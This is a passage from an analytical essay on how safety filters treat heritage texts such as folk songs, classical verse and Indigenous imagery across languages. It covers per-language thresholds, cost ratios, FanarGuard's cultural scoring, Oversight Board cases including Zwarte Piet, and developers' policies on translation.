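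The correct label should then be among those kept about 90% of the time. When Vangala and Vangala calculated one *q* from all the languages together, they met this target on average but not in every language. With a separate *q* for each, every language came within about one point of the target. Some languages then needed more human review, as the news results show.

| Language | Correct label kept, shared threshold | Sent to a person, separate threshold |
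|---|---|---|
| Somali | 77.5% | 42.9% |
| Tigrinya | 83.7% | 26.4% |
| Swahili | 86.8% | 16.5% |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 96.4% | Under 8% |

With the shared threshold, only 9.5% of Somali articles went to a person, and 79.5% of the labels the system assigned by itself were correct. The separate threshold raised that accuracy to 94.4%. The improvement depends on having people who can read the deferred articles in Somali.

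Vangala and Vangala conclude that 100 to 200 labelled examples per language are enough, but the examples must resemble the texts that the system will process. When they set thresholds on one official part of the tweet collection and tested them on another, the labels kept included the correct one for only 79.8% of Moroccan Arabic tweets. Thresholds set on tweets would probably work even less well on ballads.

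A developer could use harmless heritage texts to set a safety filter's threshold. With 200 Somali folk tales, the developer could choose a threshold that flags 10 of them, or 5%. The true false positive rate could still be from about 2% to 9%, and the developer would also have to check how much harmful Somali text the filter misses at that threshold. Nobody appears to have tested this approach on folk tales.

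Setting a separate threshold for each language does not make a classifier equally useful in all of them. Yao and colleagues tested three commercial classifiers on 1,000 voice-assistant requests in each of 51 languages. With a shared threshold, one classifier handled 59% of English requests automatically but only 27% of Javanese ones. The researchers then set separate thresholds so that about 5% of the automatic decisions in each language would be wrong. The share of requests handled automatically was still 17 to 19 percentage points higher in English than the average for the other languages.

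### Objections

Public test items can leak into training data, so a model may learn to pass the test without improving on other texts. Famous epics are probably in the training data already, but the test's prompts and labels are not. Researchers could publish half the test and keep the other half private. If a model later did much better on the public half, leakage would be a likely reason. Unpublished recordings would make good private items if their owners agreed.

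Small languages may not have enough qualified reviewers. Professional translators and adapters for one benchmark in Mustafa and Wu's review earned $19 to $54 an hour, and another benchmark required more than 20 institutions. A community with few experts could start with about 76 texts per group, enough to detect a very large difference.

Reviewers can still label text well in a small language. In a set of hate speech competitions covering Assamese, Bengali, Bodo and English, reviewers agreed most often on Bodo, the language with the fewest digital resources.

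Some sacred or restricted material should not leave the community at all. Wuhrmann and colleagues share their benchmark only with approved users, but even that may be too open for a ceremonial song. Sending the song to a company's filter would also disclose it. The community could run open models on its own computers and publish only the counts, but it could not test a commercial filter this way. If the community wrote a substitute text instead, the results might not hold for the original.

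Finally, a filter with no false positives may be catching nothing. In one comparison that Mustafa and Wu cite, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails had an F1 score of 66.5% on Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, but only 0.06% on Chinese. A score that low means the filter caught almost no harmful Chinese text. It could have passed a test made up only of harmless Chinese poems, but the harmful controls would reveal the failure.

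## Whose norms should set the threshold

Anyone who sets a filter's threshold must decide what counts as harm and how many false positives to accept to prevent it. Two curators could agree that a curse on a rival sect is harmful but disagree about how many harmless hymns the filter may block to catch it.

A ratio makes the second question clearer. Let *C* be how many times worse it is to miss a harmful text than to flag a harmless one. In the imagined archive of 10,000 folk texts, the lower threshold missed 10 harmful texts and wrongly flagged 495 harmless ones. The higher threshold missed 30 and wrongly flagged 99. The two are equally costly when

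*10C + 495 = 30C + 99, so C ≈ 20.*

A curator should choose the lower threshold only if missing one harmful text is more than about 20 times as bad as wrongly flagging one harmless text. That is plausible for a threat against a living person, but hardly plausible for an insult in a wedding song.

If missing a harmful text is *C* times as bad as flagging a harmless one, the filter should flag a text when its probability of harm, *p*, is above 1 ÷ (1 + *C*). Above that threshold, the expected loss from flagging the text, 1 − *p*, is smaller than the expected loss from letting it through, *pC*. The threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad and about 5% if a miss is 20 times as bad. This rule assumes that the filter's score is a true probability of harm, which real scores seldom are.

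Improving a filter's accuracy does not determine what *C* should be, and even a perfect filter would need a definition of harm. Companies, governments, courts, communities and users all have some claim to decide both.

### One rule for everyone

Meta, X and YouTube apply largely the same rules to all users, with temporary exceptions for elections and crises, according to Elswah and colleagues. Company representatives told them that this treats posts about the same event equally, wherever the users live. It also lets a company tell an authoritarian government that outsiders cannot edit its policy. Elswah and colleagues leave open whether this prevents governments from influencing the rules. Moderators found a single policy easier to learn, and an archive that publishes songs from ten countries would have only one set of rules to check.

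Applying a single rule everywhere is difficult because someone has to write it, and many "global" policies began with US law and norms. These policies can be too lenient for other cultures as well as too strict. Moderators in North Africa had to approve images that they considered immodest by local standards. Tamil users complained that platforms ignored caste-based harassment because policies written in the United States did not mention caste.

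That complaint does not fit every platform, since Facebook's hate speech policy listed caste in 2021, according to *Oversight Board Selects Case on Depiction of Zwarte Piet* (2021), the company's notice about a Dutch folk figure people often play in blackface. But Facebook's explanation of its blackface ban begins with American history after the Civil War, then adds that the practice continues elsewhere. A rule that began in America can still be right for the Netherlands, but the company has to show why.

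Global policies can also have local parts that users cannot see. In a case about slurs in South Africa, the Oversight Board asked Facebook to explain how it enforced its confidential slur list in different markets. If such a list includes a word from an old song, the singer cannot find out in advance.

### Rules for each region

TikTok varies some of its policies, such as those on nudity and violence, by region or country. Its moderators told Elswah and colleagues that they would remove a video of a woman in short sleeves if it came from a Gulf country but allow the same video from Tunisia. One moderator had instructions to measure visible cleavage in centimetres. TikTok also let Kenyans post about khat, a plant chewed as a stimulant, but removed such posts by Tanzanians.

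Local rules can account for context that a global rule ignores. In principle, a platform could allow traditional dress in a video from Namibia and keep a stricter nudity rule elsewhere. Local rules work less well for heritage that crosses borders. Under TikTok's khat policy, a Swahili song about the plant could stay up if a Kenyan posted it and come down if a Tanzanian did.

A text can also challenge local norms. One Indian company banned Tamil-language criticism of Periyar, a philosopher whom many people in South India celebrate, but allowed the same criticism in another Indian language. The company could therefore ban a satirical Tamil poem about Periyar but allow its translation. Elswah and colleagues warn that local rules can suppress speech about women's rights, LGBTQ+ people and politics. They also found that moderators often forgot which interpretation applied to which region.

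JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform for Swahili speakers, moderates posts according to each country's norms, laws and context. It assigns posts to moderators who know the language variety and relies mostly on people rather than software. Elswah and colleagues report that users were largely satisfied.

This is probably the best of these arrangements for a folk song, because someone who knows the dialect and customs decides. But JamiiForums has only about three million users, and a much larger platform would need far more moderators. Local knowledge also does not protect against a bad local law.

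### Regional values inside the filter

A developer can train a moderation classifier on a region's values instead of writing separate rules for human reviewers. *FanarGuard* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar, 2025) describes a classifier from Qatar that does this for Arabic and English. The classifier scores a user's request and a model's answer together, from 1 to 5, on harmlessness and on "cultural alignment". For instance, if a user asks whether it is all right to eat frog meat, an ordinary safety filter would accept "yes", but that answer conflicts with dietary norms in many Arab societies.

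The team began with complaints from users of Fanar, an Arabic chatbot, about answers that conflicted with Arab norms. It grouped the complaints into themes and expanded them into a list of topics that includes polygamy, inheritance, apostasy, blasphemy laws and homosexuality. The rest of the cultural training data came mainly from language models:

1. Models wrote about 22,000 questions on the listed topics.
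2. Other prompts told models to answer either in line with Arab and Middle Eastern values or in line with Western liberal ones.
3. The team added examples from existing safety datasets whose answers might differ between the two cultures.
4. A panel of language models scored the answers from 1 to 5.

After removing many high-scoring examples to balance the data, the team had about 468,000 examples with harmlessness scores and 434,000 with cultural scores. They used Google Translate to translate English material into Arabic. Human raters gave a sample of the translations an average of 4.49 out of 5, but two of the three lowest-rated items contained poems that had lost some of their poetic quality.

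The team used the average of the panel's scores for harmlessness but the lowest score for culture. If four judges gave an answer 5, 5, 4 and 2, it would get 4 for harmlessness and 2 for culture. A single strict judge can therefore determine the cultural label, so the team had in effect favoured caution before anyone chose a threshold.

To test the classifier, the team collected 1,008 culturally sensitive questions, mostly from the chatbot's users, and paired them with 1,448 answers. Three people with doctorates in the social sciences, two in Egypt and one in Sudan, rated the answers. In the table, the average error is the typical distance from the human ratings, and the consistency measure equals 1 when raters agree perfectly.

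| | Average error | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| One human rater against the other two | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Language-model judges | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| FanarGuard, largest version | 0.79 | 0.54 |

Fatehkia and colleagues conclude that the filter agrees with people better than people agree with each other, but this holds only for average error, not for consistency. The comparison also favours the filter, because the team compared it with the average of all three raters but compared each rater with the average of only the other two, which smooths out individual quirks less.

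The filter did about as well as its competitors on ordinary safety tests. Its mid-sized version had an average F1 score of 0.84 in English, against 0.86 for the best rival, and 0.82 in Arabic, against 0.83. These tests do not measure how it handles literature.

#### What about irreverent Arabic verse?

Abu Nuwas, who wrote in Baghdad around 800, is famous for poems that praise wine and mock the pious. If a student asked a chatbot to translate one, FanarGuard would score the request together with the translation. Its judges are instructed to give the lowest cultural score to an answer that promotes views in conflict with core religious values. The highest score goes to answers that uphold those values, or to factual and neutral content that does not involve sensitive areas.

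A judge might treat the translation as neutral if it distinguished use from mention, but otherwise it might give the translation a 1, and that score would become the label. A filter trained on such labels could easily learn to block the poem. This prediction is based only on the instructions, since nobody appears to have tested the filter on classical verse.

The team has a reasonable case for its approach. Fanar's users had objected to some of the chatbot's answers, and a school in Doha may want a chatbot that respects local values. The team also published its topics and instructions, which is much more than many companies disclose, so critics can see what the filter is meant to penalise.

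But the team deliberately left out differences within Arab societies and concentrated on contrasts with the West. Abu Nuwas's irreverent poems are also part of the Arab heritage, and a filter could block classics like these if its scale treats piety as the region's culture and irreverence as a departure from it.

### National law

Laws have some advantages over a company's policy. They are usually public, and in many countries citizens can challenge them in court or vote for people who will change them. They can also protect heritage from a platform.

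In April 2015, Brazil's culture ministry posted on its Facebook page a 1909 photograph by Walter Garbe of two Botocudo people, members of an Indigenous group. The woman in the picture had bare breasts. Facebook removed the photograph, and Culture Minister Juca Ferreira announced that the ministry would sue (Leal, *Brazil Culture Minister to sue Facebook over censored photo*, Agência Brasil, 2015). The ministry argued that Facebook had violated Brazil's constitution, a UNESCO convention on cultural diversity and the country's right to self-determination, according to Graphic Online's *Brazil to sue Facebook for blocking photo of indigenous woman from 1909*.

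The ministry had a good argument that a company abroad should not decide which historical photographs Brazilians may see. But the state was claiming self-determination for the nation, and the people in the picture belonged to a minority within it. The reports do not include the Botocudo's views on the photograph. A law letting a ministry publish such images would not necessarily give the community any control over them.

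National law can also threaten heritage, especially where a government is hostile to a minority or bans blasphemy. Tamil users told Elswah and colleagues that they suspected platforms of suppressing posts about politicians when local governments used their legal powers. One country's law can affect the rest of the world, as when Meta based its former ban on "shaheed" partly on US government lists.

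The law also does not settle most questions about how sensitive a filter should be. A wedding song that mocks the bride is legal in most places, but a company may still want to keep it out of an app for children.

### Human rights standards and a Dutch folk figure

International human rights standards can be used to judge both company rules and national laws. Meta's Oversight Board applies a test from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that protects freedom of expression. A restriction must be based on a clear and accessible rule, serve a legitimate aim such as protecting others' rights, and be necessary and proportionate. The treaty binds states, but Meta has promised to respect it under voluntary UN principles for businesses.

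These standards can limit the influence of one culture's morality. In its decision on photographs of bare-chested Indigenous women, the Oversight Board cited UN guidance that restrictions to protect morals must rest on "principles not deriving exclusively from a single tradition". Meta had argued that its nudity rule protected users' sensitivities. The Board gave more weight to the women's privacy than to this argument, and a minority rejected "community sensitivity" as a justification in that case.

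People can apply the same test and reach opposite conclusions, as happened with Zwarte Piet, or "Black Pete". In Dutch tradition, Zwarte Piet is the servant of Sinterklaas, who brings children gifts. The Oversight Board's *Depiction of Zwarte Piet* (2021) concerns a 17-second video that a Facebook user in the Netherlands posted on December 5, 2020. The video shows a child meeting Sinterklaas and two white adults dressed as Zwarte Piet, in black face paint and Afro wigs. One of them puts a hat on the child's head and says that the child looks like a real Pete. Fewer than 1,000 people saw the post, and one of them reported it.

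Facebook removed the video under a rule against blackface that it had announced four months earlier. The user replied that the child had enjoyed the post and that "the color does not matter". The Board had no reason to doubt the user's sincerity, but the rule treated all blackface as an attack unless the post condemned it or raised awareness. The removal followed the rule, and the dispute was about whether the rule was justified.

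A majority of the Board upheld the removal. They accepted that many Dutch people enjoy the tradition without racist intent, but relied on evidence that it harms Black people in the same society. The Dutch Ombudsman for Children had found that portrayals of Zwarte Piet can contribute to bullying and exclusion, and some Black children were reportedly afraid to go to school during the festival. The majority argued that many such posts together create a degrading environment, even if a single family video does little harm. People could still post versions of the character without blackface.

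The minority thought that this evidence did not adequately link the video to the harm. They worried that a rule based on accumulated harm is hard to distinguish from one that protects people from feeling offended. They also objected that a company could distort an ongoing debate in Dutch society. Facebook had consulted more than 60 outside people and groups about its policy on stereotypes, but the minority wanted to know how much of that work took place in countries with the Sinterklaas tradition.

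The majority and minority disagreed about both what counts as harm and how many innocent posts to sacrifice. The majority counted the combined effect of many posts as harm, while the minority wanted a closer link between the harm and the post in question. The majority also preferred a general rule because judging each user's intent would be slow and uncertain, but the minority considered the rule too broad.

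The majority had the stronger case on harm. An old, sincere and popular tradition can still frighten children in the same town. It is less clear whether removal was the best response, because the majority rejected warning labels and screens as inadequate without showing how well these measures would have worked.

The argument from accumulated harm also applies only to public posts. A historian who asks a model to translate a nineteenth-century description of Zwarte Piet is not posting it on Facebook. The Board noted that human rights law would not normally let a state ban blackface outright, so the case is not a general argument for blocking texts about Zwarte Piet.

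Human rights standards do not set a numerical threshold. In the wampum belt case, the Oversight Board tried to judge whether Meta's choice was proportionate and asked for information about the classifier's performance and threshold, but Meta said it did not have enough time to prepare it. The Board warned that a filter can perform well on average but badly on a small category of posts where mistakes matter most. Meta had done no specific research on how false positives affected art or Indigenous users.

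### The community whose heritage it is

People who keep a tradition usually know best what it means, and they lose most when a platform removes posts about it. In 2016, Diamantha Aweti Kalapalo posted a video of a funeral ceremony in the creator's own village in Brazil's Xingu reservation. YouTube removed it under its child safety policy, which includes a ban on sexually explicit content, according to *Indigenous creators are clashing with YouTube’s and Instagram’s sensitive content bans* (Daros, 2024). A member of the Kalapalo could have told YouTube that the video showed a funeral. Meta was concerned that an outsider might have taken the images in the Himba posts without permission, but there is no such doubt in this case.

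Indigenous peoples also have a stronger claim than ordinary users under international standards. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples recognises their rights to their cultural practices and calls for states to obtain their free, prior and informed consent to laws that affect them. According to the Oversight Board, Minority Rights Group argued in a comment on the wampum belt case that Meta should therefore consult these communities when it writes its rules. A UN expert on freedom of expression has asked companies to work with Indigenous groups on better ways to assess nudity in cultural and artistic contexts.

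Control over heritage includes the right to keep it private. A community might want a filter to allow funeral videos posted by its members but block copies that tourists have taken out of context. The Oversight Board gave extra weight to posts by Indigenous people and wanted Meta to consider whether outsiders misrepresent a practice. A classifier that examines only the image cannot distinguish a community member's welcome post from an outsider's exploitative use of the same picture.

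In Brazil, a state agency has sometimes published the images. *Políticas de silenciamento da nudez de mulheres indígenas Waimiri Atroari no facebook* (Barros, Araújo and Avelino, 2019) analyses pictures of bare-breasted Waimiri Atroari women from the page of the government's agency for Indigenous peoples. It treats Facebook's policy as a way of silencing the women. A community-based rule would also have to account for whether the agency had the women's permission.

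Deciding who speaks for a community is harder. Dutch families who love Zwarte Piet and Black Dutch children who fear him belong to the same society. In the invented wedding song, the singers may regard "fat" as praise, but the bride may hate the joke. A panel of elders, performers or scholars could miss her objection.

People outside the community may also have a legitimate interest. If an old poem curses a neighbouring sect, members of the poet's sect can explain its imagery and its place in a ritual, but they should not be the only judges of whether a new recording, posted during a riot, threatens their neighbours. A community's judgement is therefore less reliable on how a text affects the people it attacks than on what the text means.

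### Adjustable settings

Another option is to let users, or the organisations that build products on a model, set the threshold. A folklore archive and a children's app have different needs and don't have to use the same threshold. For this reason, Fatehkia and colleagues designed their classifier to produce scores instead of a fixed verdict. An archive could ignore the cultural score, while a religious school could set a strict minimum for it.

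Adjustable settings also let a company avoid some moral judgements. OpenAI argues that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The company still has fixed rules, but they cover fewer cases than a full moral code would.

Adjusting a filter's threshold changes how much of a given kind of material it blocks, but not the definition of harm behind the score. FanarGuard's harmlessness judges, for example, were also instructed to consider Arab culture and Islamic values, and to rate an answer that is highly disrespectful to either as extremely harmful. An archive that turned off the separate cultural score could therefore still find irreverent verse blocked by the harmlessness score.

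The person who chooses a filter's threshold is often not the person it affects. But users can't fairly decide everything for themselves, because someone who publishes a threatening message imposes the risk on other people. A user's preference for fewer blocks is therefore a much better reason for loosening the filter on a private translation tool than on a public platform.

### What developers allow in translation

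OpenAI distinguishes between changing text that a user supplies and producing new material. Under the Model Spec rules that thezvi summarised, a model could be allowed to translate an old letter containing someone's medical details even if it would refuse to reveal similar details unprompted.

The outright ban covers only sexual content involving minors, so it does not apply to adult love poetry, however explicit. A model may still refuse to translate such a poem because other rules apply or because it misjudges the text. But the rules do take into account that a translator works from an existing text.

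Anthropic took a stricter view of explicit translations in 2024, when it compared its safety classifiers' flags with "concern scores" that one of its models had given to a sample of conversations. The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit material, and Anthropic counted these cases as misses because its usage policy forbade them. An archived Anthropic policy banned using its products to generate pornographic content.

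A scholar of erotic verse might count some of the same cases as correct decisions. If Anthropic had lowered the threshold to catch more explicit translations, its measured recall would have improved, but the scholar would have seen more false positives in the same conversations because the two define harm differently.

The comparison also revealed false positives by the company's own standard. The classifiers often flagged harmless conversations about the fighting abilities of Dungeons & Dragons characters. Epics contain plenty of similar material, but the study did not report on them or other heritage texts.

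Anthropic has since replaced its *Usage Policy* (2024), so how it treated explicit translations in 2024 is not evidence of its current rule. One purpose of the current *Usage Policy* is to prevent people from using the company's products to create or contribute to real-world harm. It is hard to see how translating a centuries-old love poem about adults for a scholar would cause such harm.

A company could reply that its filter cannot verify a poem's age, so a user might pass off an explicit story about a real colleague as an old manuscript. That is a good reason to check for living people and for content about children, but not to block every explicit poem, because most poems about long-dead or imaginary lovers pose neither risk.
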